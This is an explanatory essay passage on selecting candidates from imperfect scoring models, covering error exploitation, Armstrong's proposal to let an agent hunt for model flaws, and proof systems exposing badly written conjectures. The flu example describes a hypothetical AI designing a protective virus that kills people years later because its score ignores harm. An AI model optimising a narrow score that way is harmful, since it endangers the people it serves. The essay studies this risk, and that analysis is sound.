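Real tests greatly improve the final choice. Suppose a laboratory tests the ten highest-scoring candidates out of 1,000 and can measure their true merit exactly. With the less accurate model, the best of the ten has an expected merit of about 2.6, compared with 1.4 for the top-scoring candidate alone. With the more accurate model, testing ten raises the expected merit from 2.3 to about 3.0. The laboratory gains more from testing when the model is less accurate, because the ranking among the top ten is then mostly luck.

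Model errors are often not normally distributed. Suppose a model scores molecules accurately, except that it mistakenly adds 10 to the score of one molecule in 1,000. A random sample of 1,000 molecules has a 63% chance of including at least one with this error. That molecule will almost certainly have the top score, although on average it is no better than a molecule picked at random. A generator that learns what triggers the error can fill the top ten with such molecules, and the ten tests would then find nothing useful.

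### Using an agent to find a model's flaws

In 2016, Armstrong proposed using this tendency. People would give an agent a model of molecules, planets or a society and let it pursue a goal as hard as it could. If they tested the agent's 1,000 best suggestions for a drug, they would probably find one that worked. If none did, they would learn that their model of how molecules interact was very poor.

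*Formal Conjectures* already works somewhat like this. AlphaProof and other systems regularly try to prove and disprove its statements, and the maintainers find that most successes reveal a badly written statement. They correct it and run the systems again. The method works well here because a mathematician can check a surprising result with little effort, by reading a short proof, seeing which unintended case it relies on, and comparing the statement with its source.

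In other fields it is harder to tell a flaw in the simulation from a discovery. Armstrong imagined an agent that solves an economic problem by setting interest rates to −1%. Several central banks had already set rates slightly below zero when he was writing, but an economist might take the suggestion for a gap in the model, because savers would hold cash instead. If modelers "correct" the model whenever a suggestion looks absurd, they will remove some of the agent's best ideas along with the errors.

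The method also reveals only the model's false positives, because the agent never reports candidates that the model wrongly rejects. To find those, a team has to test some randomly chosen candidates with low or middling scores. Most of these tests will fail, which makes them hard to justify to the laboratory's funders.

An agent whose goals concern only its model has no reason to deceive the people who study its solutions, but it can still produce a dangerous solution by accident.

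### A cure that kills later

In Armstrong's flu example, an AI's virus protects people but kills them years later. The AI could produce such a virus without wanting to kill anyone. If its score depends only on immunity, a deadly virus scores the same as a harmless one that protects equally well, so the AI has no reason to prefer the harmless one.

If the model can represent death, people can avoid choosing a deadly design, such as a virus, by looking for deaths in the simulation, as Armstrong suggested. They have to run the simulation for long enough, since a run that ends after one year won't show deaths in the third year. If the model leaves out the process that causes the deaths, the virus will look safe even after 50 simulated years.

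Real trials have the same limit on time. If 1,000 volunteers take the treatment and none dies of it within a year, the 95% upper bound on the risk of death in that year is about 0.3%. The trial provides no direct evidence about the third year. A risk of one in a million would kill 1,000 people if a billion took the treatment, but ruling it out even for the first year would take about 3 million volunteers.

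Armstrong concluded that people must not only understand how a solution works but also make sure that it does nothing else. This is easier when the agent can choose only from a narrow range of outputs. The genome of a flu virus has about 13,500 letters, which leaves plenty of room for an effect nobody asked for. An agent that can only pick from a library of existing drugs has far less room, and doctors may already have years of records on what those drugs do to people.
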